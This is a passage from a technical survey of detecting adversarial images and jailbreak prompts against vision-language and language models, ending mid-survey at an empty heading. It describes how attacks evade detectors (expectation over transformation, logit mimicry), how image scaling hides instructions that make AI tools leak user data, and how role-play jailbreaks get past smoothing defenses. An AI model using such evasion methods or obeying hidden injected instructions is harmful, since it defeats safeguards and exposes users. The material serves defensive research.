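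On LLaVA, VALD flagged 4% of clean images and at least 99.1% of attacked ones. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, it flagged 7% of clean images and 91.2% to 98.7% of attacked ones. The attacks it missed on Qwen3-VL seem to have been mostly harmless, because running all four stages on every image raised the scores by at most 0.002.

Without a defense, LLaVA took 1.8 seconds to describe an image. With VALD, it took 1.9 seconds if the image passed the first check and 22.9 seconds if it went through all four stages. SmoothVLM took 52.7 seconds. When 5% of images were attacked, VALD averaged 3.8 seconds, and about 57% of the images it flagged were real attacks. If 1 image in 1,000 were attacked, nearly all alarms would be false, but the average time would fall to about 2.7 seconds. A false alarm adds about 21 seconds but doesn't make the description worse. Running all four stages on every clean image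 slightly raised LLaVA's average score, to 0.733.

The threshold has to match the kind of images the system receives. When Kadvil and colleagues used the same threshold on a second collection of photographs, VALD still caught nearly all attacks but flagged more clean images.

### An attack that survives cropping

M-Attack crops the image during optimisation, so the finished manipulation has to work on many different parts of the picture. The next table shows how well VALD recovered LLaVA's descriptions when all ten copies used the same kind of change.

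| Kind of copy | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.359 |
| Masked pixels | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.687 |
| Blur | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.707 |
| Mixture of all four | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.673 |

Crops worked almost as well as blur against the first two attacks but recovered nothing from M-Attack, whose undefended score was 0.360. JPEG compression at quality 30 raised that score to 0.701. The mixture did worse than blur alone because some of its copies were crops that still carried the attack. But it protects a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect and might otherwise have chosen crops.

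More altered copies don't always help. Against M-Attack, VALD's score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that when enough descriptions repeat an error, the language model no longer treats it as an exception. When they added heavy noise to a picture of two motorcycles, most of the altered copies produced descriptions of three motorcycles, and the combined description repeated the error.

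M-Attack tests VALD only partly. It is optimised to withstand cropping, but not blur, masking or compression, and it isn't designed to keep the distance between vectors below VALD's threshold. An attacker who knew VALD's whole procedure could include all of these in the optimisation.

### Similarities to many phrases

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP's similarity scores instead of comparing free text. CLIP scores an image against 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The detector summarises this profile of 70 scores in 43 numbers. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, then classifies the image as clean or attacked.

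Only two of the 43 numbers measure stability. One is the average similarity between the vector of the original image and those of three slightly altered copies. The other is how much the 70 scores change on average. The alterations are small shifts, mild blur and slight changes in properties such as contrast.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks, the detector caught 74.1% of attacks at 5% false positives when it used only the scores for each category of phrases. Adding the two stability numbers raised this to 88.3%, a larger gain than any other single addition gave. The complete set reached 92.9%. Because the network learns from examples, it can use abnormally low drift as well as high drift as a sign of an attack.

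Making the altered copies takes most of the running time, which rose from 13 to 29 milliseconds per image when they were added. A detector trained only on PGD images recognised four other attacks, with AUROC values between 0.90 and 0.998. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far optimised attacks against the detector itself, the average AUROC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on a second collection of images. The detector was still useful against those attacks, but much less reliable than against attacks not designed to evade it.

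### Changing the question instead of the image

An image that an attacker has optimised for one question may not work for others. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite the question in five ways, then split each version into three simpler questions about visible facts. The vision-language model answers all 15, and the language model combines each group of three into one answer. The final answer is the majority of these five.

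On a test of questions about photographs, an attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 86.2% to 44.5%, and PDA raised it to 75.4%. Accuracy was only 45.3% with SmoothLLM's method of swapping characters in the question, and 45.2% with voting over ordinary paraphrases. Rewording alone barely helped in this comparison, which suggests that breaking the question into smaller ones, as PDA does, was important. An attack that makes the model call a T-shirt "jeans" may not change its answer about whether the main garment covers the upper or lower body.

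On a second task, naming the object in an artificial picture, PDA also raised accuracy on clean images from 62.5% to 75.8%. Breaking up a question evidently helped the model there even without an attack, so part of the improvement is probably unrelated to attacks.

JPEG compression alone raised accuracy on attacked photographs to 68%, compared with 75% for PDA alone. Combining PDA with JPEG compression gave 77%, and combining it with random changes to the image gave 80%. When Xu, Luo and Liu optimised the attack over many rewritten questions, PDA's accuracy fell only to between 70% and 74%. They used PDA to correct answers, but a defender could also treat disagreement among the five answers as a sign that the image had been manipulated.

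### A certificate for free-text answers

The certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to free text by having a second model sort the responses into classes. The classes may be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands a robot can carry out, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The defender adds noise to the image but not to the question, and counts the responses in each class.

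With two classes, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the more common class. The second model may make mistakes, however. If it mislabels each response with probability ε, the share q that it reports for the majority class is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For example, if q is 0.80 and ε is 0.05, p is 0.83. If q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least q. A defender who doesn't know the error rate can therefore use q in the formula for R without overestimating the radius.

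This argument assumes that the second model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose 60% of the responses are harmful, and the second model labels 30% of those harmless but never mislabels a harmless one. It then labels 58% of all responses harmless, and the defender would certify "harmless" although most responses are harmful. Small changes to the image still can't alter which label the second model gives most often.

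Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with a set of harmful requests and σ = 0.5. Certification usually requires at least 10,000 noisy copies. With 100 copies, the average radius was about half as large as with 10,000 and about 60% as large as with 1,000. On four high-end graphics processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The method could not certify one request as harmless because the model gave mostly harmful answers to it under noise.

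The certified radius is small compared with the attacks in this section. On a 224×224 colour image, changing every pixel value by 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. With σ = 0.5 and the same 99.9% confidence level, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75, even if all the responses are harmless. The limit is about 1.2 for 1,000 copies and 1.6 for 10,000. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, so it does not hold if the attacker changes the request.

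### Instructions that appear when the system resizes an image

The tests so far assume that a small change preserves the content of an image, but in an image-scaling attack, the change reveals hidden content. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after an AI system shrinks them. The security company used them to extract users' data from systems including Google's Gemini command-line tool, and reports that the attack also works on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark, among others. According to Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts*, the attack builds on a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig.

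The attack works because shrinking an image discards information in a predictable way. The simplest method might keep one pixel from every 4×4 block, so someone who changed only those pixels would alter about 6% of the original image but every pixel of the smaller one. Other methods calculate each new pixel from several neighbours, so the attacker has to adjust those neighbours together. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* explains that the researchers made these changes mainly in dark areas, where people are less likely to notice them.

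Whether a test that makes small changes can detect this attack depends on whether the defender makes them before or after the system shrinks the picture. After shrinking, the instructions are ordinary visible text. Mild blur or compression would probably leave them readable, so the model would respond to every copy the same way and the instability score would be low. A small shift or blur before shrinking might break the hidden text, because the pixels would no longer combine as the attacker planned. A defender could also compare the model's description of the shrunken picture with its descriptions of full-size sections.

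Shrinking the image as a test could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. If a system normally reads images at full size, hidden instructions may be readable only in the smaller copy. The difference between the two responses would correctly raise an alarm, but the model might already have followed the instructions. The defender should therefore run the model on the smaller copy without access to email, files or other tools.

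According to CyberInsider, Trail of Bits recommends simpler measures: limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact image that the model receives, and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Showing the image matters most for command-line tools, where, as SecurityWeek points out, the victim may never see the smaller image.

### Audio

A defender can apply the same test to speech by transcribing a recording and a slightly altered copy, for example one with a lower sampling rate. Suppose a manipulated recording sounds to people like "play some quiet music", but the system transcribes it as "open the front door". If the system transcribes the altered copy as "play some quiet music", the two transcripts differ in most of their characters, and the defender can flag the recording. Counting changed characters makes more sense here than for image descriptions,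 because a recording usually has one correct transcript. Background noise or an unfamiliar accent can still make the transcripts of a harmless recording differ.

A model that answers speech directly may not produce a transcript. The defender then has to either compare the model's replies, which can vary in wording as much as replies to images do, or ask the model for a transcript first.

Audio systems also process recordings before the model receives them. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that attackers can use to inject instructions. As with resized images, a defender would need to check the recording before and after this processing, because someone listening to the original might hear nothing unusual.

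## Attacks optimised to survive transformations

An attacker who expects a defense to blur, compress or add noise to an image can look for a manipulation that still works after these changes, which keeps the instability score low. The third premise of the test by small changes is that attackers do not or cannot do this. Researchers have shown that attackers can do it against image classifiers, and have measured how much larger the manipulation has to be. There is much less evidence for language models.

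### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). An ordinary attack looks for a small change δ to the image x that makes the classifier f as confident as possible in the attacker's chosen label y′. Expectation over transformation looks for a δ that does this on average over random transformations t:

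minimise E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), y′)] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in y′. E_t is the average over the transformations, and ε limits the size of the change. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so at every step the program draws a few random transformations, works out how each pixel affects the loss under each one, and changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss on average. Athalye and colleagues also measure the size of the change after the transformation, in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see.

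A defender gains little against this method by choosing transformations at random. The attacker can't predict which transformation the next run will use, but only needs to know the range the defender draws from. A manipulation that works for almost every transformation in that range will almost always work on the next run.

Athalye and colleagues tested such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random target label for each. The transformations combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and random noise. Over 1,000 new transformations of each attacked photograph, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9%.

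The unaltered photographs did worse under the same range of transformations, with the classifier labelling them correctly only 70.0% of the time. Part of this shortfall is ordinary error, since the classifier labels only about 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly without any transformation. But even the photographs it normally gets right kept their label at most about 90% of the time. The attacked images were therefore probably more stable than the clean ones, so a detector that looked for changing labels would have tended to flag the clean images instead.

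The same method works on physical objects if the attacker treats printing, lighting and camera angle as transformations. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled an unaltered print correctly every time. A baseball with an altered pattern was classified as espresso in 59 photographs, as something else wrong in 31 and as a baseball in ten.

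When the attack missed its target, the classifier often gave a related wrong label, such as "revolver" or "holster" instead of "rifle" for the turtle. Taking more photographs would do almost nothing to help a defender recover the correct label. A detector that compared exact labels could still flag the change from "rifle" to "revolver", so an attack can prevent a defender from recovering the correct label without fully evading detection.

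Athalye and colleagues' conclusion that defenses based on random transformations are not secure is too general, given the limits they describe for their own method. The method is not guaranteed to work against transformations outside the range that the attacker prepared for, and it can fail if the limit ε is too small or the range too wide. In the extreme case, a defender could stop every attack by replacing every pixel with a random value, but this would also destroy the picture.

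### Transformations that give the attacker no direction

The search needs a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Some transformations don't provide a usable one. If a defender rounds pixel values to 16 levels, 0.40 and 0.42 both become 0.40, while 0.44 jumps to 0.467. Between jumps, the rounded image doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. JPEG compression also includes a rounding step.

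An attacker can get around this with a stand-in gradient. The program applies the real transformation when it checks the result, but uses a smooth approximation to calculate how to change the input. For rounding, the simplest approximation treats every pixel as unchanged. This is wrong for almost any tiny change but right on average over larger ones, because a rounded value rises about as much as the original over a wide enough range. For JPEG, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of the compression, as Kim and colleagues did for their fake portraits.

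The approximation doesn't have to be accurate, because the attacker can discard any image that fails against the real transformation. He and colleagues used this approach against colour-depth reduction. They ran the search on a copy of the classifier without the rounding step, started it from many random points, and kept the images that also fooled the classifier with rounding. They note that success isn't guaranteed, but the attack almost never failed in their tests. They also tried searching directly among the rounded images. On MNIST digits reduced to black and white, this method also succeeded every time, but its changes were about twice as large.

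A defense can therefore look strong only because it disrupts the attacker's search for a manipulation that works. When an attack fails against a defense that includes rounding or compression, the evaluator needs to know whether no such manipulation exists or whether the search program had no useful direction to follow.

### What the attacker pays in the linear case

For a linear classifier, the calculation of boundary distances gives the exact extra change an attack needs to survive noise. Noise of standard deviation σ flips an image's label in only 0.1% of copies if the image lies about 3σ past the boundary. The best direction is still straight across the boundary, so the attacker only has to make the change larger. If the clean image lies at distance D from the boundary, an ordinary attack needs a change just larger than D, and one that survives the noise needs about D + 3σ.

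The defender can raise this price by adding more noise, but the noise also affects the clean image. The table gives both effects.

| Noise σ | Noisy copies of the clean image that flip | Change needed to keep flips of the attacked image near 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1D | Practically none | 1.3D |
| 0.33D | About 0.1% | 2D |
| 0.5D | 2.3% | 2.5D |
| D | 16% | 4D |

With strong noise, however, the attacker doesn't have to aim for 0.1%. A detector can't flag every image that flips as often as a typical clean one, so the attacked image only has to be as stable as the original. A change of 2D is enough at any noise level, since it leaves the image as far from the boundary as before, but on the other side. In this simple case, a test that adds noise can at most double the change the attacker needs.

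Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so an attack may cost more or less than this.

### Beating feature squeezing

He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it works. They used a Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, excluding those the classifier already got wrong.

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image, so they differ in the size of the change they made. The figures are average Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

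| What the attack had to beat | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Reduced colour depth (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| The detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter was the best single squeezer on CIFAR-10 against static attacks, which ignore the defence, but an attacker who knew about it did not need to change the image any more than without it. On MNIST, a larger 5×5 filter even made the attack easier, reducing the average change needed to 0.61, presumably because so much smoothing makes the digits harder to tell apart. A squeezer's detection rate on static attacks is evidently a poor guide to how much it hinders an attacker who knows about it.

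To beat the combined detector, He and colleagues ran a search that used gradients from the original image and the filtered one. They left out the colour-reduced copy, which gives no gradient, but still counted an image as a success only if its score over all three versions stayed below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images scored 0.168 on average, lower than the 0.225 average for the clean images they came from.

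The distances are upper limits on the smallest change needed, as one pair of figures shows. On CIFAR-10, beating the combined detector took a smaller change (0.601) than beating reduced colour depth alone (0.945). An image that beats the combined detector with such a low score gets almost the same wrong prediction after colour reduction, so it beats that squeezer too. The search against colour reduction therefore missed smaller changes, and better searches might reduce the other figures as well.

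The changes on CIFAR-10 are hard to see. A distance of 0.601 corresponds to a typical change of just under 3/255 per pixel value, compared with about 1/255 for the undefended classifier. On MNIST, the typical change is 17% of the range from black to white. He and colleagues call this change very small, but people would notice it on a black background, even if they could still read the digit.

The result for MNIST also depends on the threshold. He et al. used 0.3076, taken from an early evaluation of the detector, and their attacked digits had an average score of 0.209. Xu et al.'s fuller evaluation set the threshold for the same two squeezers at 0.0029, which most of these digits would probably have exceeded. The attack wasn't optimised to score below 0.0029, so its scores don't show whether it could have. This doubt doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where the later threshold of 1.14 was far more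 lenient.

### Beating the noise test

Roth and colleagues' noise test is harder to beat by making the wrong label survive when noise is added. Hosseini and colleagues first tried an attack modelled on expectation over transformation, which averaged the loss over ten noisy copies at every step. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the test caught between 49% and 88% of the attacked images, depending on the strength of the noise.

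The attack failed because it only kept the wrong label's score highest under noise, whereas the noise test also detects shifts in the scores that leave the label unchanged.

Hosseini and colleagues' second attack, which they call a logit mimicry attack, therefore targeted the scores. They recorded the average scores of clean images in each class, with and without noise, and looked for an attacked image that matched both sets for its target class. This cut the test's detection rate to at most 2.2% at 5% false positives, so an attacked image was less likely to cause an alarm than a clean one.

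The mimicry attack evaded the test while changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, the same limit that Roth and colleagues had used, and more than 99% of its images still fooled the classifier. These images lacked the narrow region that Roth and colleagues had found around attacked images, and were nearly as robust to noise as clean ones.

As a countermeasure, Hosseini and colleagues then trained a small neural network to recognise mimicry images from their scores, and it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate. When they attacked the classifier and this new detector together, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of new attacks designed against it.

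They conclude that class scores cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The experiments support a narrower conclusion because they cover only one network, one dataset and one small type of detector. They also report each noise strength separately, while the full noise test takes a vote over several kinds and strengths of noise. An attacker would have to match all of these at once, which may be harder. Still, the results show no sign that the retrained detectors were getting better at detecting the attacks.

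Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Instability under noise also appears not to be intrinsic, because it results from how ordinary attacks search, and an attacker who searches differently can avoid it.

### What a perfect detector would imply

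These breaks concern particular detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt very good results. Tramèr proves that anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a classifier that labels attacked images correctly, as long as the changes are half as large as those the detector can catch.

A detector is robust at an image x up to distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every altered version of x within that distance, either raises an alarm or gives the right label.

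1. Run the detector on the incoming image x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that label.

Suppose that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search will then find an accepted image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. If the detector accepts x̂ in the first step, that label is also correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

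The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. Being able to raise an alarm therefore increases the robust distance by at most a factor of two, as in the linear case.

An image has thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows a practical way to do the second step, which searches every image within a given distance for one that a neural network accepts. The new classifier is possible in theory but would be far too slow to use. So an excellent practical detector could exist without making an equally good practical classifier possible.

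Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked versions of its training images, but does much worse on new ones. If extra computation doesn't help to build robust classifiers, even an impractically slow classifier with record robustness would be a breakthrough. This part of the argument is a judgement about the state of research, and a method that used extra computation to improve robustness would undermine it.

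### Checking published claims

To apply the theorem, Tramèr converts each detector's published results into a single figure:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate).

If a CIFAR-10 detector flags 5% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks of up to 8/255, and its classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong, their combined robust accuracy is at least 85%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 85% accuracy against attacks of up to 4/255. The best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%.

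Tramèr calculated the classifier accuracy implied by the results of 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them it was higher than any existing classifier had achieved. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results imply at least 67% accuracy against attacks with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. One of the largest gaps was for a 2019 CIFAR-10 detector, which implied 75% accuracy where the best classifier reached 30%.

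Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr reads their figures as estimates for the worst possible attack. A detector that fails the check may well have caught every attack it was tested on. Failing the check indicates only that the same detection rate is unlikely to hold against all attacks of that size.

A detector that passes the check may still be weak. Tramèr's table lists the noise test with a robust accuracy of at least 66% for changes of up to 8/255. This is below the best classifier's 79% at half that distance, so the claim looks plausible, but the mimicry attack evaded the test almost completely. The outcome also depends on which results are used in the formula. Roth and colleagues' best figures for CIFAR-10, against ordinary attacks, would give a robust accuracy of about 95%, which would fail the check.

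The certified results of the time fit the theorem closely. One certified detector guaranteed 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255, and the best certified classifier guaranteed 39% at half that distance. The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance, so it gives no reason to doubt the guarantees of defenses that mask part of an image.

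### Attacks from 2026 under compression and noise

Many recent attacks are not optimised to survive transformations, and how well they survive varies greatly. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, April 2026) tests manipulated images that make the vision-language model Qwen-VL answer harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate after different changes to the image.

| Change to the image | Attack success rate |
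|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% |
| Light blur (3×3) | 9% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 10% |
| Cropping to 90% | 7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 or 0.02 | 91% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 19% |
| Brightness or contrast up 10% | 85% |
| Brightness or contrast down 10% | 16% |

Comparing the model's responses before and after JPEG compression at quality 90, which is hardly visible, would have given a very strong signal, while the same test with weak noise would have given almost none. The attack seems to depend on fine details that compression, blur and resizing disturb, but weak random noise leaves enough of them in place. Li and colleagues suggest that spreading their changes evenly over the image may help the changes survive common transformations, but their measurements support this only for weak noise and slight increases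 in brightness or contrast.

Each percentage comes from about 100 requests. The attack is designed to use one image for many requests, so these results provide little evidence about how survival varies between images. The search did not include any transformations, so a low survival rate describes an attack that was not optimised to survive them. An attacker who expected JPEG compression might achieve a much higher rate.

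*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for adversarial patches on models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The paper counts an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. Under JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades a picture, the success rate was still 90% on one model (OpenVLA) and 100% on the other (π₀-FAST). Under random noise or reduced colour depth, it was between 98% and 100%.

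Robots also fail without an attack, in 23% of tasks with OpenVLA and 14% with π₀-FAST. Heavy compression might raise these rates, so some of the failures at quality 10 could be due to the defense. But it is unlikely to explain most of them, because Han and colleagues also counted how often the robot carried out the action the attacker wanted, and this share stayed close to what it was without compression. The share fell most under the strongest compression and colour reduction, mainly on OpenVLA.

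The contrast probably comes more from the kind of manipulation than from the models. Compression is designed to preserve visible objects, such as a patch, while discarding faint detail like the changes in the April study. An operator who expects patches would do better to mask parts of the image than to compress all of it.

Survival can also depend on which transformations the attack was optimised to survive. M-Attack, for example, survived cropping but not blur. A single survival rate under "common transformations" hides these differences. The useful figure for a detector is the survival rate under the specific transformation it applies, measured on attacks optimised to survive that transformation.

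### Adaptive tests of SmoothLLM

Expectation over transformation is harder to apply to text than to images. An attacker can't change a letter by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, and there is no gradient for swapping one character for another. The search program GCG instead uses gradients for tokens to suggest replacements. SmoothLLM makes this harder because it randomly changes characters and takes a vote, so the token gradients no longer indicate how a replacement would affect the final result.

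Robey and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes against a surrogate, a similar defense that does have gradients and smooths over changes to tokens instead of text. They then used these suffixes on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. The suffixes were no more successful than ones optimised for a model with no defense.

The test is a fair first attempt, but it can't establish that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks. Changing a single character can split a word into quite different tokens, so a suffix that withstands the surrogate's changes may not withstand the real ones. The attack may have failed because the surrogate was a poor imitation. Gradient-based searches are also poorly suited to this purpose. Nasr and colleagues call them still unreliable for language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. The test also covers only optimised suffixes, although prompts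 in ordinary language had already got past SmoothLLM fairly often without any preparation.

Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time, tested MELON but not SmoothLLM.

A detector that flags a prompt after a single refusal might still catch an adaptive attack that wins SmoothLLM's majority vote. With ten altered copies, a jailbreak prompt needs about a 55% chance of working on each copy to win the vote half the time, but about a 93% chance to avoid detection half the time.

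### Cost, visibility and transfer

A defender can argue that the test is worthwhile even if prepared attacks succeed, because evading it may require an attacker to use more computing time, make a more visible change, or give up an attack that also works on other systems. Researchers have measured each of these drawbacks in only a few cases.

The best measurements are of how much larger the change to the input must be. To beat feature squeezing, He and colleagues had to make changes about three times as large on both datasets. They also combined three detectors of other kinds on CIFAR-10, and beating all three at once raised the average change only from 0.11 to 0.18. The mimicry attack on the noise test did not need a higher limit on the size of the change. If the original change was barely measurable, one three times as large may still be invisible, so the increase matters most where the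 original change was already almost noticeable.

An attack generally has to change an input more to survive a wider range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues give the example that surviving rotation alone takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Some of their attacked images were indistinguishable from the originals, while others had visible marks. Different transformations can also require conflicting changes, as the whole and cropped versions of Kim and colleagues' portraits did. Defenders may therefore gain more by combining very different transformations than by strengthening a single one.

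Averaging over ten noisy copies at every step makes a search roughly ten times as long, which is a modest increase in computing time for attacks on image classifiers. The same factor would matter more for jailbreak suffixes, since testing every GCG candidate on ten altered copies would take about 2.6 million runs of the model for each suffix. Robey and colleagues point out that SmoothLLM itself needs 20 runs or fewer for a prompt, so the attacker has to do most of the computing, at least until the attacker reuses a finished suffix. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, so their success rates don't show how difficult an attack would be for somebody with a small computing budget.

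Evidence about transfer is the most limited. He and colleagues tested whether images designed to evade one of their three other detectors also evaded the remaining two. The rates ranged from 18% to 96%, depending on the pair, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use may fail, but defenders can't rely on that. Robey and colleagues' surrogate suffixes transferred no better than ordinary ones. Neither experiment measured whether a manipulation that survives transformations works less well on other models. This can't be a general rule, because M-Attack survives cropping and needs no access to the model it attacks.

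## Prompts that attack through their meaning

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, calls a jailbreak prompt semantic if it meets two conditions. The text is fluent, meaning about as predictable to a language model as ordinary writing, and it contains no short passage whose removal would stop the attack. Typical examples are role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. For instance, a pupil might ask the homework helper to play a retired teacher who reads the answer key aloud. That prompt is an ordinary paragraph, with no gibberish suffix for a defender to delete or damage.

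### The preservation dilemma

Transforming a prompt in a way that preserves its meaning won't stop a semantic attack, because the attack lies in the meaning. Destroying the meaning may stop it, but the defender doesn't know which prompts are attacks and has to transform them all, which damages harmless prompts too. If this is right, no transformation can stop these attacks while leaving harmless prompts usable.

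A model's decision to refuse depends on a prompt's wording as well as its meaning, but the argument assumes that only the meaning matters. For example, the small model refused far more legal requests after researchers reworded the introduction. A rewrite that preserves the meaning can therefore change whether the model refuses.

The argument also assumes that a transformation either keeps or loses a prompt's meaning as a whole. The pupil's prompt contains a request (for the answer key) and a frame (the retired teacher). A summary might keep the request and lose the frame, and the helper would then probably refuse. Experiments would be needed to show whether transformations do this often enough to be useful.

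### Six models and 100 public prompts

Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and research datasets, and wrote some themselves. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens. The researchers ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using the default settings of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

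Four of the defenses in the audit work on altered copies of the prompt:

- SmoothLLM took a vote over ten copies with 10% of the characters swapped.
- Erase-and-Check deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end and passed the remainders to a safety filter.
- Self-denoised smoothing masked 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies, had the model fill the gaps, and took a vote.
- Semantic smoothing took a vote over seven rewritten copies.

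Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what they expected if the attacks worked through their meaning. SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing would leave the attack success rate the same or raise it. Erase-and-Check would give the same rate however much text it deleted, because no deletion would leave a plain harmful request. In self-denoised smoothing, the model would rebuild the story from the words around the gaps, so the results would follow the model's tendency to refuse.

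The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
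| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% |

No defense moved the mean by more than 2.7 percentage points. But four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so no defense could improve their results. All the evidence on whether the defenses help comes from Phi-4 and Granite. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense, since those four models did better with no defense than Phi-4 or Granite did with any of the four defenses.

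Semantic smoothing fits the dilemma best. The attack success rate rose on both vulnerable models, though the increases could easily be due to chance. Responses to the rewritten copies of a prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken, so a detector that looks for disagreement between them would have found little. Pratap and colleagues suggest that rewriting may occasionally help an attack by putting the request into words that the model hasn't learned to refuse.

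Erase-and-Check had a mean success rate of 13.16% at all three depths, as predicted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exact match suggests that the three depths shared one set of responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ollama's default temperature is 0.8, so new responses at each depth would normally have given slightly different totals.

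The rise on DeepSeek-R1, from 0% to 11%, is harder to explain. Erase-and-Check only decides whether to reject a prompt, so it can't make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. If jailbreaks were equally likely in both runs, all 11 jailbreaks would occur in the defended run only about once in 2,000 cases. Perhaps the judge made more mistakes in one run, or the implementation let the model answer the shortened prompts. Something other than the defense Kumar and colleagues designed seems to have affected this column, and it may have affected others.

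Self-denoised smoothing did not behave as predicted on Granite, where it halved the success rate from 56% to 28%. Pratap and colleagues describe the defense as adding noise, but chance would produce a fall of this size in fewer than one case in 1,000. It is also the largest change in the table, twice the size of the rise on Phi-4 that they call the largest single-turn effect in their study. They suggest that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play for Granite to refuse. Damaging a semantic attack can therefore stop it on some models, although the same defense raised the rate on Phi-4. (About 7% of the runs with this defense ended in errors, and the rates leave them out.)

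### When random changes weaken a refusal

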